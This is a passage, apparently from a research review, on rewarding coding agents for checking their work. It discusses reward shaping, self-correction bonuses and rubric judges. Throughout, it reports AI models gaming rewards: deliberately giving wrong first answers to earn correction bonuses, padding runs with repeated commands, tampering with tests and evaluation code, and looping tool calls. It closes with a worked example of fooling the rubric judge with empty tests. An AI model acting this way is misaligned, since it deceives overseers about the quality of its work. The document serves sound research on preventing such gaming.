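Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition that lacks this form may make a worse way of behaving optimal, unless it only rescales the whole reward or the trainer knows something more about the task. A particular bonus could still be harmless on some tasks, but the trainer has no general guarantee that it will be.

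If checking isn't worthwhile under the main reward, potential-based shaping won't make it worthwhile, because shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged. If checking is already worthwhile, shaping can at most help the agent learn this sooner. To make an agent check more than the main reward justifies, the trainer has to change which behaviour is best, and then the guarantee of potential-based shaping no longer applies.

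In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied learners that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. He showed that, for several such algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the initial estimates and leaving the rewards unchanged. This safe form of shaping only gives the learner a better starting guess, which experience can then correct.

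Language-model trainers may not get that benefit. The basic group-relative method uses only each attempt's total reward. With γ = 1, potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every attempt's total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. To have any effect, the shaping must be applied to individual steps. The step credit that Peng and colleagues used to select examples for imitation has the right form for this, with the estimated chance of success as the potential.

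### Rewarding errors that the agent catches

Alternatively, a trainer could reward a check only when it finds something, for example by giving a bonus when a test fails and the agent then makes it pass. A test that can never fail would earn nothing, which removes the simplest kind of empty check. But the agent would then get more reward if it has errors to catch.

Suppose the agent can fix the date bug correctly on its first try, for a reward of 1. With a bonus of 0.2 for each caught error, it could first write a wrong version, let a test fail and then write the right one. If the extra work reduces the reward by 0.05 and the repair succeeds 95% of the time, the expected reward is 0.95 × 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.09. Training would reinforce attempts with a careless first draft and an easy repair because they would earn more than careful ones, even if the agent never planned this.

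Research on self-correction met this problem in a simpler setting, where a model answers a question and then gets a second try. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called SCoRe. They had found that ordinary outcome reward taught the model to give its best answer first and then leave it almost unchanged. To encourage real corrections, they added a bonus to the reward for the second attempt. If r_1 and r_2 are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

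r_2 + α(r_2 − r_1)

with α = 10. The first attempt earns r_1. The totals for the two attempts together are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 11 |
| right | right | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |
| right | wrong | −9 |

If training credited both attempts with the total reward, a model that knew the answer would earn far more by getting it wrong the first time. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. The first attempt earns more when it is right, and r_1 is already fixed by the time the model writes the second. SCoRe also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. This penalty is especially strong on first attempts during an initial training stage, when only the second attempt earns reward.

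A little algebra shows how much depends on this separation. If the first attempt also received a fraction γ of the second attempt's reward, its credit would be

r_1 + γ[r_2 + α(r_2 − r_1)] = (1 − γα)r_1 + γ(1 + α)r_2

For a given second attempt, a correct first attempt lowers this credit whenever γα is greater than 1. With α = 10, this means any γ above 0.1. SCoRe uses γ = 0. Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which keeps γα below 1, but the model went back to leaving its first answers unchanged.

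On a set of mathematics problems, adding the bonus to the method raised accuracy on second attempts modestly, from 62.6% to 64.4%, and left accuracy on first attempts at 60.0%. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the full method's first attempts were slightly less accurate than the original model's, at 52.4% compared with 53.7%, a difference of only about two problems.

Without that separation, a model can learn to fake corrections, as later work found. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an image-reading model to write both answers in a single response. They tested a reward from an earlier method that gives 1.0 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The reward applied to the whole response. After about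 200 training steps, the model began to work out the correct answer, deliberately write a wrong one, and then make a trivial correction. Training became unstable and the model's overall reasoning got worse.

The extra reward for starting wrong was only 0.25. But Ding and colleagues used a group-relative method, which scores each response against the others in its group. If every response in a group ended correctly and half began wrongly, those that began wrongly would get +1 and the others −1.

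They fixed the problem without removing the premium. In the first stage of training, they excluded the first answer from the update, so the model could learn to correct mistakes without learning to make them. They also penalised changes to how it wrote first answers. In the second stage, they included the first answer in the update only when both answers were right or both were wrong. The finished model averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.8% when they skipped the first stage. That was only one point higher than the best ordinary outcome-reward method they tested, which reached 70.7%.

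Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, also report that in their own code, a model gave worse first answers to earn a correction reward. When they reran SCoRe on two newer models with α = 10 and separate credit for each attempt, first answers stayed more accurate than those of the untrained models, which suggests that the safeguard works.

Their own method has a different defence. The model answers a question, writes an argument against its answer, judges that argument and then gives a final answer. A right first answer earns 1 and a correct judgement earns 0.4. A right final answer usually earns 1, but it earns 2 if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong, because the model then has to find a new answer. A model that is right throughout therefore earns 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4, and one that recovers from two wrong answers earns 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. The model gains nothing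 by starting with a wrong answer, even if it is certain to recover.

Coding agents are more like the model Ding and colleagues trained than like SCoRe. They write a candidate, test it and repair it in one long run, and the basic group-relative method gives the whole run the same advantage. To use SCoRe's safeguard, a trainer would have to find the point where the candidate was complete, evaluate the code at that point and credit the earlier steps separately. Luo and colleagues did the first two when they replayed their runs, but a trainer would have to do all three for every attempt, which is far more work than counting failed tests that later passed.

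## What happened when agents were paid for running tests or calling tools?

During training, coding agents have gamed a reward for checking their work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent for completing the stages of a coding job, including reproducing a bug and verifying the fix. Without a penalty for repetition, the agent learned to pad its work with commands that achieved nothing. In a smaller experiment, a controller given a fixed bonus for running tests kept testing and often didn't finish its tasks. Rewards for calling other kinds of tools have led agents to call them far too often or not at all.

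### Coding agents that repeated themselves

The agent in *Lean4AgenticRL* explores the task, writes a plan and then carries it out. Other language models turn the plan into stages with conditions and assign the steps of the run to them. A stage succeeds if its conditions hold when the agent leaves it. Programs test some of the conditions, and a language model judges the rest. To pass the verification stage, the agent must have run checks whose results support the fix, not just say that the tests passed. This makes the reward stricter than a verification bonus.

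Let α be 1 if the finished work passes and −1 if it fails, and let β be 1 if the stage succeeds and −1 if it doesn't. Each step in the stage then earns

α + 0.5β if the work passes, or α + 0.2β if it fails.

Steps in a failed attempt therefore earn −0.8 in a successful stage and −1.2 in an unsuccessful one. The stage rewards apply only in groups where every attempt fails or at least three-quarters pass, because outcome reward is a less reliable guide there. But normalisation also magnifies small rewards in these groups. The trainer compares steps from the same stage across attempts. If every attempt fails, and half of those steps earn −0.8 and the other half −1.2, the judge's verdict therefore counts as much as passing or failing normally would.

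Wang, Friedland and colleagues saw that an agent could exploit the judge. If a condition calls for repeated attempts at a fix, for example, the agent can run the same test command several times. They wrote six rules, which penalise:

- running the same command a third time in a row
- running a command that does nothing, such as a pause
- printing a fixed piece of text from the command line
- running a script that only prints fixed text
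- taking a step with no action before the end of the run
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between

A step that breaks a rule earns at most −1, even if the work passes.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B once with these rules and once without them, for 30 steps each. The model solved 44.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 56.0% after training with the rules and 49.4% after training without them. The agent trained without the rules repeated 66.8% more commands than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with the rules. It printed fixed text, ran placeholder commands and repeated read-only commands, which filled its context window and contributed little to the solution.

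The agent therefore still improved while gaming the reward, but only about half as much as it could have. A run with outcome reward alone improved for about 15 steps and then fell back to near its starting level by step 20, so adding even the gamed reward may have been better than not adding it. These were short runs on one small model, and another run might have gone differently.

With the rules in place, Wang, Friedland and colleagues saw almost no gaming of the kinds that the rules cover. That finding doesn't cover subtler gaming, such as a test that only checks whether the date function returns some date, which would break none of the six rules. The rules also have no effect when the work fails and the judge has already rejected the stage, because those steps get a reward of −1.2 whether or not they break a rule.

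The judge seems fairly accurate. Another model reviewed 5,912 of its stage rewards and disagreed with 4.84% of them. But an average error rate offers little reassurance once training begins, because training will favour whatever behaviour the judge wrongly accepts.

The judge can also accept a careful check that reached the wrong conclusion. In one task, the agent had to write text-replacement rules that turn a chess position into every legal next position. A 27-billion-parameter model, partway through its training, spent 50 steps on final verification. It found and fixed three bugs in how it handled castling, then tested 50 positions without a failure. The judge passed the stage, but the work failed two of the four official tests because the rules let a king castle out of check. Nothing about this was gaming. The checks were real and the agent acted on them, but a reward for verification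 would have gone to an agent that was wrong about its work. (The researchers scored this run afterwards, so the reward did not affect training.)

### What other developers have disclosed

Two other developers have described agents gaming the outcome rather than a reward for checking. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reviewed training runs in which hidden tests decided the reward. Agents tampered with tests in 3.7% of runs and with the evaluation software in 8.3%, and in 30% they fitted the patch too closely to tests they could see. None of these behaviors was associated with success. Agents solved 60.0% of tasks overall but only 51.6% in the runs with overfitted patches. The success rate was higher, at 72.3%, in the 4.3% of runs where agents looked up the finished solution.

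The Qwen team then filtered out tasks with unreliable tests and monitored agents during each run. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, similarly had a model examine 731 benchmark runs by Claude Opus 4.8 for signs that the agent had retrieved a known answer.

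Tampering with a test gained the agents little in these cases because hidden tests decided the reward. If a trainer instead gave agents a bonus whenever their own tests passed, editing those tests would be one of the easiest ways to earn it.

### A fixed reward for running tests

A fixed bonus had a more drastic effect in a 2026 course project by two students. They left the language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, unchanged and had it write all the code and tests. A separate controller network with about 7,000 parameters chose each step from eight actions: make a small edit, refactor, revise, critique, write a test, inspect, run the tests or terminate. Its input was 30 numbers, including the number of failing tests and its last three actions, but not the code itself. Each episode began with a buggy Python program and ended when the controller chose to terminate or after 20 steps.

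The students compared three rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for terminating with all the visible tests passing and 0 otherwise. The cost-aware reward also subtracted something for the text the model processed and the tests it ran. The shaped reward added eight terms to the sparse one, meant to encourage disciplined checking:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each test that stops failing | +0.05 |
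| New valid test | +0.05 |
| New test catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Terminating without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Too many redundant tests | −0.02 |

For each reward, they trained five controllers with different random seeds and tested them on 29 problems not used in training. Excluding the best and worst seeds, the controllers solved about 74% of the problems with the sparse reward, 78% with the cost-aware reward and none with the shaped reward. The language model alone solved 79% in a single attempt.

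Four of the five shaped controllers did well at first, solving 80–90% of a ten-problem sample after about nine updates. Three of these had dropped to zero by update 19 and the fourth by update 29. The remaining controller never solved anything. Late in training, the shaped controllers behaved very differently from the cost-aware ones:

| | Cost-aware reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that run tests | 8% | 31% |
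| Share of actions that terminate | 19% | 4% |
| Average episode length | 5.2 steps | 14.5 steps |

At first the controller earned 0.02 for every test run after an edit. The students tried to close this loophole by counting only the first run after each edit, but all five controllers collapsed anyway.

The table of rewards helps explain why. Under the new rule, the controller could still earn 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 in bonuses over 20 steps by alternating between edits and test runs. If the repetition penalty applies only to the same action twice in a row, that is also the most it could have earned from test runs under the old rule.

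Other terms are worth much more. This is what a controller could earn in 20 steps without ever terminating, assuming that a new test which catches a bug earns both of the bonuses for new tests:

| Behaviour | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and run the tests, ten times | 10 × 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Write a valid new test at every step | 20 × 0.05 − 19 × 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Leave the bug alone and write a test that catches it at every step | 20 × 0.15 − 19 × 0.02 | 2.62 |
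| Break ten tests and fix them again, five times, running the tests after every edit | 10 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.05 | 2.70 |

The penalty for redundant tests could take up to 0.40 off the two middle rows. Even after that deduction, two of the four behaviours earn more than the reward of 1 for success. The last behaviour works because the controller earns 0.05 when a test stops failing but loses nothing when a test starts failing. Breaking and fixing just four tests each time would earn 1.20. Potential-based shaping would prevent this by subtracting 0.05 for each newly broken test.

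These totals are upper limits, and the controllers probably earned much less. The language model wrote the edits and the tests, so a controller could not choose to break ten tests or count on catching the bug. The shaped controllers also edited less than the others, which makes a cycle of breaking and fixing unlikely. The bonus for running tests can't explain much by itself, because a controller ran tests in 31% of its 14.5 steps, or about 4.5 times per episode, which earned at most 0.09. Any large gain must have come from the other reward terms, but the students do not break down what the controllers earned.

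Refusing to terminate was not the best way to exploit this reward. A controller could collect bonuses for 17 steps, then fix the code, run the tests and terminate, which would add the full 1 if the fix worked. Its 30 numbers included the step count, so it had the information to do this. Perhaps the controllers learned that ending early gives up bonuses, but never learned to end at the last moment. Their choices were also still fairly random after about 4,000 steps of training. Entropy, a measure of randomness, was 1.84, compared with 2.08 for choosing among the eight actions with equal probability. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether collecting bonuses was the behaviour that earned the most reward or an artefact of how the controllers learned.

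The score of exactly zero may also exaggerate the collapse. If 4% of actions were terminations and episodes averaged 14.5 steps, then about 58% of episodes in late training still ended with the controller terminating. During training the controller picked actions at random according to their probabilities, but in the final evaluation its choices were deterministic, so it presumably always took the most likely action. If running the tests was even slightly more likely than any other action, the controller might then have kept running them until time ran out.

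This was student work that tested one set of eight reward terms on one main benchmark. The students did not remove the terms one at a time, so we can't tell which ones caused the harm. Because the controller did not choose what the tests contained, the experiment is evidence that a bonus can lead to too much testing, but not that it leads to weak tests.

### Paying for every useful call and ignoring the rest

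Experiments with tool calls use full language models, but the tools mostly look up or calculate things rather than check finished work. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions using tools such as compound databases and molar-mass calculators. Each question comes with a reference list of two to six calls, 3.15 on average. One of their rewards was recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made with the right arguments, with no penalty for extra calls.

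After 100 training steps, the model had learned to call tools indiscriminately. It made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them to tools it had already used. Dariani and colleagues do not explain why this average exceeds the stated limit of 16. The model chose 98% of the reference tools, but only 20% of its calls matched the reference, compared with 85% before training. In 97% of episodes, it used up its budget without giving an answer. A missing answer counts as wrong, so the model could have answered at most 3% of the questions correctly, down from 54% before training.

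The remedy was to include precision, the share of the model's calls that match the reference. The F1 score combines recall and precision in one number. If a question needs three calls and the model makes k calls that include all three, then

F1 = 6 / (k + 3)

F1 is 1 for three calls and 0.29 for 18, whereas recall is 1 in both cases. Dariani and colleagues tried three rewards based on F1. With each of them, the model averaged 3.06 to 3.16 calls and always finished with an answer. Two of these rewards ignored the answer, just as the recall reward did. So under the recall reward, the model had probably stopped answering because another call carried no penalty and always had some chance of earning more reward, not because answers earned nothing.

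*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) has a similar reward for covering the reference calls and a penalty for exceeding a budget, such as six calls on a task that needs four. Removing the penalty lowered scores by about nine points across three benchmarks.

The same problem arises with checking, because an agent that might earn credit from one more test, and loses nothing by running it, has a reason to keep testing. Precision is harder to apply here because it requires a list of the right calls, and trainers seldom have a list of the right checks. Many different tests would expose the date bug, and an agent might sensibly run a good one three times while it repairs the code. A trainer can count exact repeats on unchanged code, as *Lean4AgenticRL* does, but deciding whether a new test is worth running requires some judgement about the test.

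Rewards for tool use can also affect a model's behavior after they are removed. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. Rewarding every tool call, useful or not, led to very high call rates and many redundant actions. The full method combined this reward with one for calls relevant to the answer, then dropped both in a second stage of training. In that stage, the model kept making three to five calls per question, while a model trained only on accuracy made about one. This supports the idea that a temporary bonus could establish a habit of checking, but the habit could just as well be one of empty checking, which might continue after the bonus is removed.

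Agents can make unnecessary tool calls even when they aren't rewarded for calling tools. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a research agent that was rewarded only for the format and correctness of its answers. After its developers gave it an additional tool, 94.6% of its calls were web searches, many of them redundant, and it almost stopped opening the pages it found. A trainer would need to know how many empty checks an agent makes without a bonus before blaming the bonus for them.

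### A model that stopped using its tools

A trainer who tries to discourage waste can get the opposite result. *S1-VL* (2026) is a model from ScienceOne AI that answers questions about scientific images and can write code to crop or enhance them. Its first reward for this kind of task was

0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency

The efficiency score was 1 for zero or one tool calls and fell as the model made more. For the consistency score, judges rated whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether the last cropped image contained enough to answer the question. A model that made no crop scored 1 for efficiency and avoided the rating of its cropped image. During training, the model stopped using tools altogether.

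ScienceOne AI reduced the weight on efficiency to 0.1, gave zero calls an efficiency score of 0, and added a bonus of 0.1 for making at least one call. A single call now earned 0.2 more than no call, which may be too much. If the judges find a crop useless, the consistency part of the reward falls by at most half of 0.3, or 0.15. So when the model can answer correctly without a crop, adding a useless one still earns it at least 0.05 more. It is also unclear whether the model could collect the bonus with a wrong answer. In the written description, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero, but the formula has no such condition.

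According to ScienceOne AI, the revision stopped the model from abandoning its tools. It cites the reward becoming more stable during training, but that would also happen if the model made one routine crop per question. Some of the crops probably helped, since the training stage that used the revised reward raised accuracy on a benchmark of high-resolution images from 86.40% to 91.38%. But ScienceOne AI doesn't compare this gain with the result of training under the old reward.

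When a model stops using a tool, that isn't always a failure. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), which also studies image tools, tool use fell towards zero during ordinary training while accuracy improved. Adding a bonus for successful tool use raised the share of attempts with at least one call from about 20% to 100%, but the model did not necessarily explore the images in more varied ways. An agent that stops running tests during training may likewise have learned that its tests rarely change the result. Trainers should check whether this is true before rewarding the agent for running tests again.

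Extra tool calls can also do harm. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for using a tool and answering correctly. Although the bonus required a correct answer, it increased both the calls that corrected a mistake and the calls that spoiled an answer the model would have got right without the tool. Checks carry the same risk, because an agent that acts on a false alarm may break working code.

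## Can a rubric reward good checks without rewarding the look of them?

A verification bonus encourages empty checks because it is the same for every check. A rubric can give a good test more credit than an empty one, which gives the agent a reason to write the good test if the judge can tell the two apart.

In Orchard, the training framework from Peng and colleagues at Microsoft Research and two universities, a judge model uses a rubric to score the record of a coding run from 0 to 1 on each of seven criteria. The process reward is a weighted average of these scores. The quality of the patch has a weight of 0.15, and the other six criteria, which concern the agent's own checks, share the remaining 0.85.

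### Scoring two runs at the date bug

The judge's instructions describe what deserves 0, 0.5 and 1 on each criterion. Here is roughly how they would apply to two of the earlier runs on the date bug. In one, the agent made a real check, and in the other, it made a wrong edit and tested only that the function returns some date.

| Criterion | Weight | What earns a high score | Real check | Test that cannot fail |
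|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | 0.15 | a small patch that addresses the cause, in files the agent has read | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Relevance | 0.18 | a test that shows the bug before the fix and passes after it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | 0.12 | several cases, including edge cases | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Rigour | 0.15 | exact assertions, not printed messages | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Discriminativeness | 0.14 | tests that a wrong or partial patch would fail | 1.0 | 0.0 |
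| Regression guard | 0.12 | running the project's existing tests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Verification integrity | 0.14 | tests that really ran, and failures that the agent acted on | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The real check loses marks because the agent tested only one date and never ran the project's own tests. The other run gets full marks for verification integrity because the agent ran its test and submitted only after it passed, and that criterion ignores how well the agent designed its tests.

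So a test that cannot fail still earns reward. If the patch is correct, a run with no checks scores 0.15, all of it for fix quality. The empty test raises the score by about 0.31, to about 0.46. The real check instead raises it by 0.67, to 0.82.

Unlike a fixed bonus, this reward affects whether the agent chooses a real check or an empty one. In the earlier model, when a real check added only 0.02 to the expected outcome reward, the agent did better by 0.02 with an empty check, whatever the size of the bonus. If the trainer adds the rubric score with a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.067 for the real check and about 0.031 for the empty one. The difference of about 0.036 is larger than the empty check's 0.02 advantage, so the agent now does better with the real check.

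But if the judge mistakes the empty test for a precise one and gives it full marks for relevance, rigour and discriminativeness, the empty test is worth 0.61, almost as much as the real one, and the agent again does better with the empty test. With these made-up numbers, the judge has to recognise the empty test about 46% of the time for the agent to do better with the real check. If the rubric had a smaller weight or checking had a smaller benefit, the judge would have to be more accurate.

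### What the judge has to go on

Peng and colleagues consider it unreliable to grade a test without knowing the right answer. They therefore give the judge the names of the hidden fail-to-pass tests and the reference patch, neither of which the agent sees. The judge uses them to score relevance, coverage and discriminativeness, which have a combined weight of 0.44. The discriminativeness score depends on whether the agent's tests would reject a patch that the hidden tests would reject. The judge must not mark the agent down for fixing the bug in a different way or for not running the hidden tests.

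Giving the judge the reference patch helps it catch tests that only look rigorous. An agent could run its faulty function, see "05/03/2026" come out as 3 May, and write a test that expects 3 May. The assertion is precise, so it might score well for rigour. A judge with the reference patch can see that the expected date is wrong. The bug report would also show this, but if the bug were less obvious, only the reference patch might show it.

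In the prompt that Peng and colleagues print, the reference includes the names of the hidden tests but not their code, so the judge still has to infer what each test asserts. The judge also doesn't run anything itself, so it has to predict whether a wrong patch would fail the agent's tests, and its prediction can be wrong.

The instructions name several kinds of empty check. A test command that finds no tests to run doesn't count as a reproduction of the bug. A script gets 0 for rigour if it prints "passed" without asserting anything, or if its exit code can't signal a failure.

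The judge may lower a score if the agent ignores an error, misdescribes a test result or submits despite a failure, but not for the failure itself. An agent needs a failing test to reproduce a bug, and the rubric treats such a reproduction as the strongest evidence of relevance. If every error message lowered the score, the agent would do better with tests that always pass. The rubric also gives the agent little reason to plant errors and then catch them, because the bug to reproduce comes with the task.

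One line in the instructions could make the judge too forgiving. According to that line, most error messages are harmless noise because the data is "outcome-resolved". If this means that the runs succeeded, the description is false for the failed attempts that occur throughout reinforcement learning, which are also the attempts where an agent is most likely to have ignored a meaningful error.

The judge sees a compressed record of each step, with the agent's reasoning, its command and a shortened output. Long outputs keep their beginning and end, where test summaries usually appear, while large file listings are replaced by a note of their size. This makes a long run readable, but it can remove a warning in the middle of an output.

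The agent can also influence the judge through its reasoning. It can write that a test "directly reproduces the issue", whether or not the test does. The instructions tell the judge to be sceptical and to quote commands and outputs, but training may still favour agents that describe their tests more persuasively.

No criterion covers the agent's final claim. An agent that can't fix the bug might submit its best attempt with a failing test and say plainly that the bug remains. The rubric gives no credit for that admission, and its top mark for integrity requires the agent to submit only after its checks pass.

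### How the score combines with outcome reward

Peng and colleagues describe adding the process reward to the outcome reward, but give no formula or weight for combining them. The weight determines whether a failed attempt can outrank a successful one. Suppose passing is worth 1 and failing 0. One patch passes without any checks and gets a process score of 0.15, while another fails after checks that the judge rates highly and gets 0.75. The successful attempt earns more if the weight on the process score is below about 1.67. If the trainer used the process score alone, the failed attempt would earn five times as much.

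In groups where every attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so the judge's scores alone determine which attempts training reinforces. A good reproduction of the bug may score highly, but so may an elaborate test that missed the error.

It is unclear how often such groups occurred. In the run with outcome reward, Peng and colleagues balanced the passes and failures in each group, but they don't say whether they did the same in the run with process reward. If they did, they would have removed most of the groups in which every attempt failed, and the judge would mainly have ranked attempts with the same outcome.

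The two methods may also be awkward to combine. The balancing method treats any attempt with a reward above zero as a success. If a failed patch earns 0 and the trainer adds the process score before balancing, nearly every failed attempt would count as a success. The trainer could avoid this by balancing on the outcome alone, or by giving failed patches −1 and weighting the process score so that it can't raise their total above zero.

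### Results on real software issues

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and tested it on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Distillation here means that a larger model scores the smaller one's output token by token.

| Training | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.4% |
| Distillation alone | 66.1% |
| Outcome reward with balanced groups | 69.1% |
| Outcome reward with distillation, without balanced groups | 69.3% |
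| Process reward | 69.7% |

Process reward has the best result, 69.7%, but it beats outcome reward with distillation by only 0.4 points and outcome reward with balanced groups by only 0.6, which is two and three issues out of 500. Each figure is an average of three evaluation runs, which reduces the noise from testing but not the differences between training runs. During training with process reward, the solve rate rose from about 60% to a peak of 70.3%. That peak is 0.6 points above the reported result, the same size as process reward's lead over outcome reward with balanced groups.

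A controlled test of the process reward would train the same model twice, with the same sampling and outcome reward, and add the judge's score in only one run. Peng and colleagues don't report such a comparison for this model. If the process-reward run didn't use balanced groups, it differs from the run that scored 69.1% in both sampling and reward. The closest comparisons suggest that the process reward didn't obviously lower the solve rate, but they can't show that it helped.

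Even a clear gain in the solve rate might not come from better checks. The fix-quality criterion directly rewards a focused patch, so an agent might get better at writing patches while its tests stay the same. A trainer could separate the two effects by removing fix quality from the rubric.

### What a rising judge score means

The judge's average score rose steadily during training and reached 0.76. Peng and colleagues conclude that the process reward improves both the solve rate and the agent's verification. But the evidence for better verification is the same score that the agent was trained to raise. The increase shows that the agent learned to produce runs that the judge scores higher. Its tests may have improved, or its tests and explanations may only have become better at getting high scores from this judge.

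The curves for the individual criteria could help, but Peng and colleagues plot only five of the seven. Fix quality, relevance, coverage, regression guard and verification integrity all rise. They leave out rigour and discriminativeness, the two criteria most likely to expose an empty test. An agent can raise its coverage score by testing more dates and its regression guard score by running the existing tests, even if none of its own tests could fail.

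The two missing criteria, rigour and discriminativeness, have a combined weight of 0.29, so a run with full marks on the other five and zero on these two would score 0.71. If 0.76 is the weighted average of all seven, the missing two could average as little as 0.17. They were probably higher, since the other five are unlikely to have been perfect. According to the caption, the plotted average is the mean of the five criteria shown, so the 0.76 might not include the missing two.

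The judge also gives all seven scores in a single answer. Its instructions are to consider each criterion separately, but a good general impression may still raise several scores together, so five rising curves are weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be.

The process reward and the solve rate both rose here, whereas in several of the earlier experiments the process reward rose while the agent got worse at its task. So the agent did not simply abandon the task to please the judge. But outcome reward without a judge raised the solve rate by almost as much, and an agent could have learned to write better patches while also learning to write empty tests that look more impressive.

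A trainer could find out by running the agent's tests from before and after training against broken versions of the code. If the later tests catch more of the mistakes, the agent has learned to check better. The trainer could also replay the runs, as Luo and colleagues did, and count how many wrong candidates the checks expose. Neither measurement depends on the judge's opinion of a test.

### Rewarding progress instead of good practice

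A different approach is to value each action by how much it advances the work. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, a training method from the phone maker vivo, do this when they prepare examples for a coding agent to imitate. At each step, a stronger model proposes several possible actions, such as inspecting a file, editing code or running a test. A verifier tries the actions in separate copies of the environment and gives each one a score:

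score = λ₁(test progress) + λ₂(closeness to the relevant code) + λ₃(agreement with the known fix) + λ₄(new information) − λ₅(tokens used) − λ₆(redundancy)

where each λ is a weight. The action with the highest score becomes the next step. Because Han and colleagues created the bugs themselves, the verifier knows the relevant tests and the part of the code that needs repair.

Running the same tests again without a meaningful edit in between counts as redundant. A test that cannot fail would also do badly, since it uses tokens and provides no information. Wang, Friedland and colleagues used explicit rules against repeated commands, but here an action can lose just because another is more useful.

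This penalty is part of preparing examples and is not itself a reward in reinforcement learning, but it could affect that stage indirectly. Han and colleagues keep the rejected actions as examples of poor choices and use them to train a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps during reinforcement learning using a rubric that another model supplies. If the rejected actions include many pointless test runs, the reward model may learn to score such runs low.

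Rewarding progress also has a weakness, because a useful check doesn't always produce visible progress. Suppose the agent has fixed the date bug and runs the project's tests to make sure nothing else broke. If they all pass, the code stays the same. The information is valuable because the tests might have failed, but a verifier that scores only what happened could undervalue it.

The second stage of preparing the examples increases this risk. Han and colleagues shorten each successful run by deleting actions that don't affect whether the final code works. Taken literally, that rule would let them delete every check that passed. They say they mainly remove repeated checks with no edit in between, so the first test after an edit should usually survive. But an agent that imitates the shortest successful runs could still learn that a careful last check is unnecessary.

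The trained reward model can also score several possible next actions while the agent is working and discard the weak ones. This takes less compute than completing many attempts and choosing the best. But if the model overrates a certain kind of empty check, training makes the agent more likely to propose that check, and the model then selects it.

Han and colleagues cite SWE-RM, an earlier study, for the argument that a reward model that is good at picking the best attempt may still give an unstable training signal. To pick the best of eight attempts, a model only has to put a good one at the top. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all eight, so mistakes lower in the ranking also affect what the agent learns.

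### Judging agents that use web pages

In coding, hidden tests limit what an agent can gain by impressing a judge. Many web tasks have no hidden tests, so a judge has to decide the outcome as well. Orchard uses outcome reward alone for its browser agent. An attempt earns 1 if every step has the right format and GPT-4.1 decides, from the screenshots and the final answer, that the agent did what the user asked. Repeated format errors earn −1, and anything else earns 0.

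With this reward, Peng and colleagues raised a small model's average success rate on three benchmarks from 52.0% to 68.4%. Judge models also decide success on those benchmarks, so judging mistakes can affect both the training and the measurement, especially if the training and benchmark judges share blind spots.

When only the outcome is judged, an agent can also work well and get no reward. Before training, Peng and colleagues had a larger model try each of 15,601 web tasks four times. It failed all four attempts on 4,934 tasks, including 2,026 where every attempt was stopped by a captcha, a test meant to block automated visitors. During reinforcement learning, they excluded attempts that ended at a captcha, so the agent wasn't penalised for being blocked but learned nothing from what it had done before that point.

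Rosset and colleagues score process and outcome separately, which would let a trainer give credit for that work. But the judge would have no successful result to compare the process score with, so that score would be easier to game.

Orchard's seven criteria would need changes for tasks like online shopping. In one of its recorded runs, the agent looks for a washable dog bed at least 30 inches long. It filters the search results for washable beds, sees one described as 35 by 23 inches, then opens the product page and reads the size there before answering. Opening the page is a real check of the length, because the page could have listed a different size. But this check has no assertion to score for rigour and no existing test suite to run.

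A better criterion would give credit only if the agent looked where a mistake would show and would have changed its answer if it had found one. Whether it would have changed its answer is hard to judge when the page confirms what it expected. But if the judge gave credit for any visit to a product page, the agent could open pages without using the information on them.

### How an agent can game the judge

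An agent may not need to deceive the judge on every criterion. The run with a wrong edit and a test that cannot fail scored 0.38. The agent could apply the same weak assertion to several dates and also run the project's existing tests. If coverage then rises to 0.5 and regression guard to 1, the score becomes 0.56, although the agent's own tests still can't catch the date bug. If the judge also mistakes the weak assertions for precise ones, the score reaches about 0.87, which is higher than the 0.82 for the run with a real check and a correct patch.

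Running the existing tests is good practice, so part of this increase is deserved. But the rubric adds up scores for separate criteria, so thoroughness on the easy ones can make up for a test that fails at its main purpose. A trainer could prevent this by multiplying the other verification scores by the discriminativeness score, so that a test that can't detect a mistake earns little for coverage or rigour. The reward would then depend heavily on the criterion that is probably hardest for the judge to assess.

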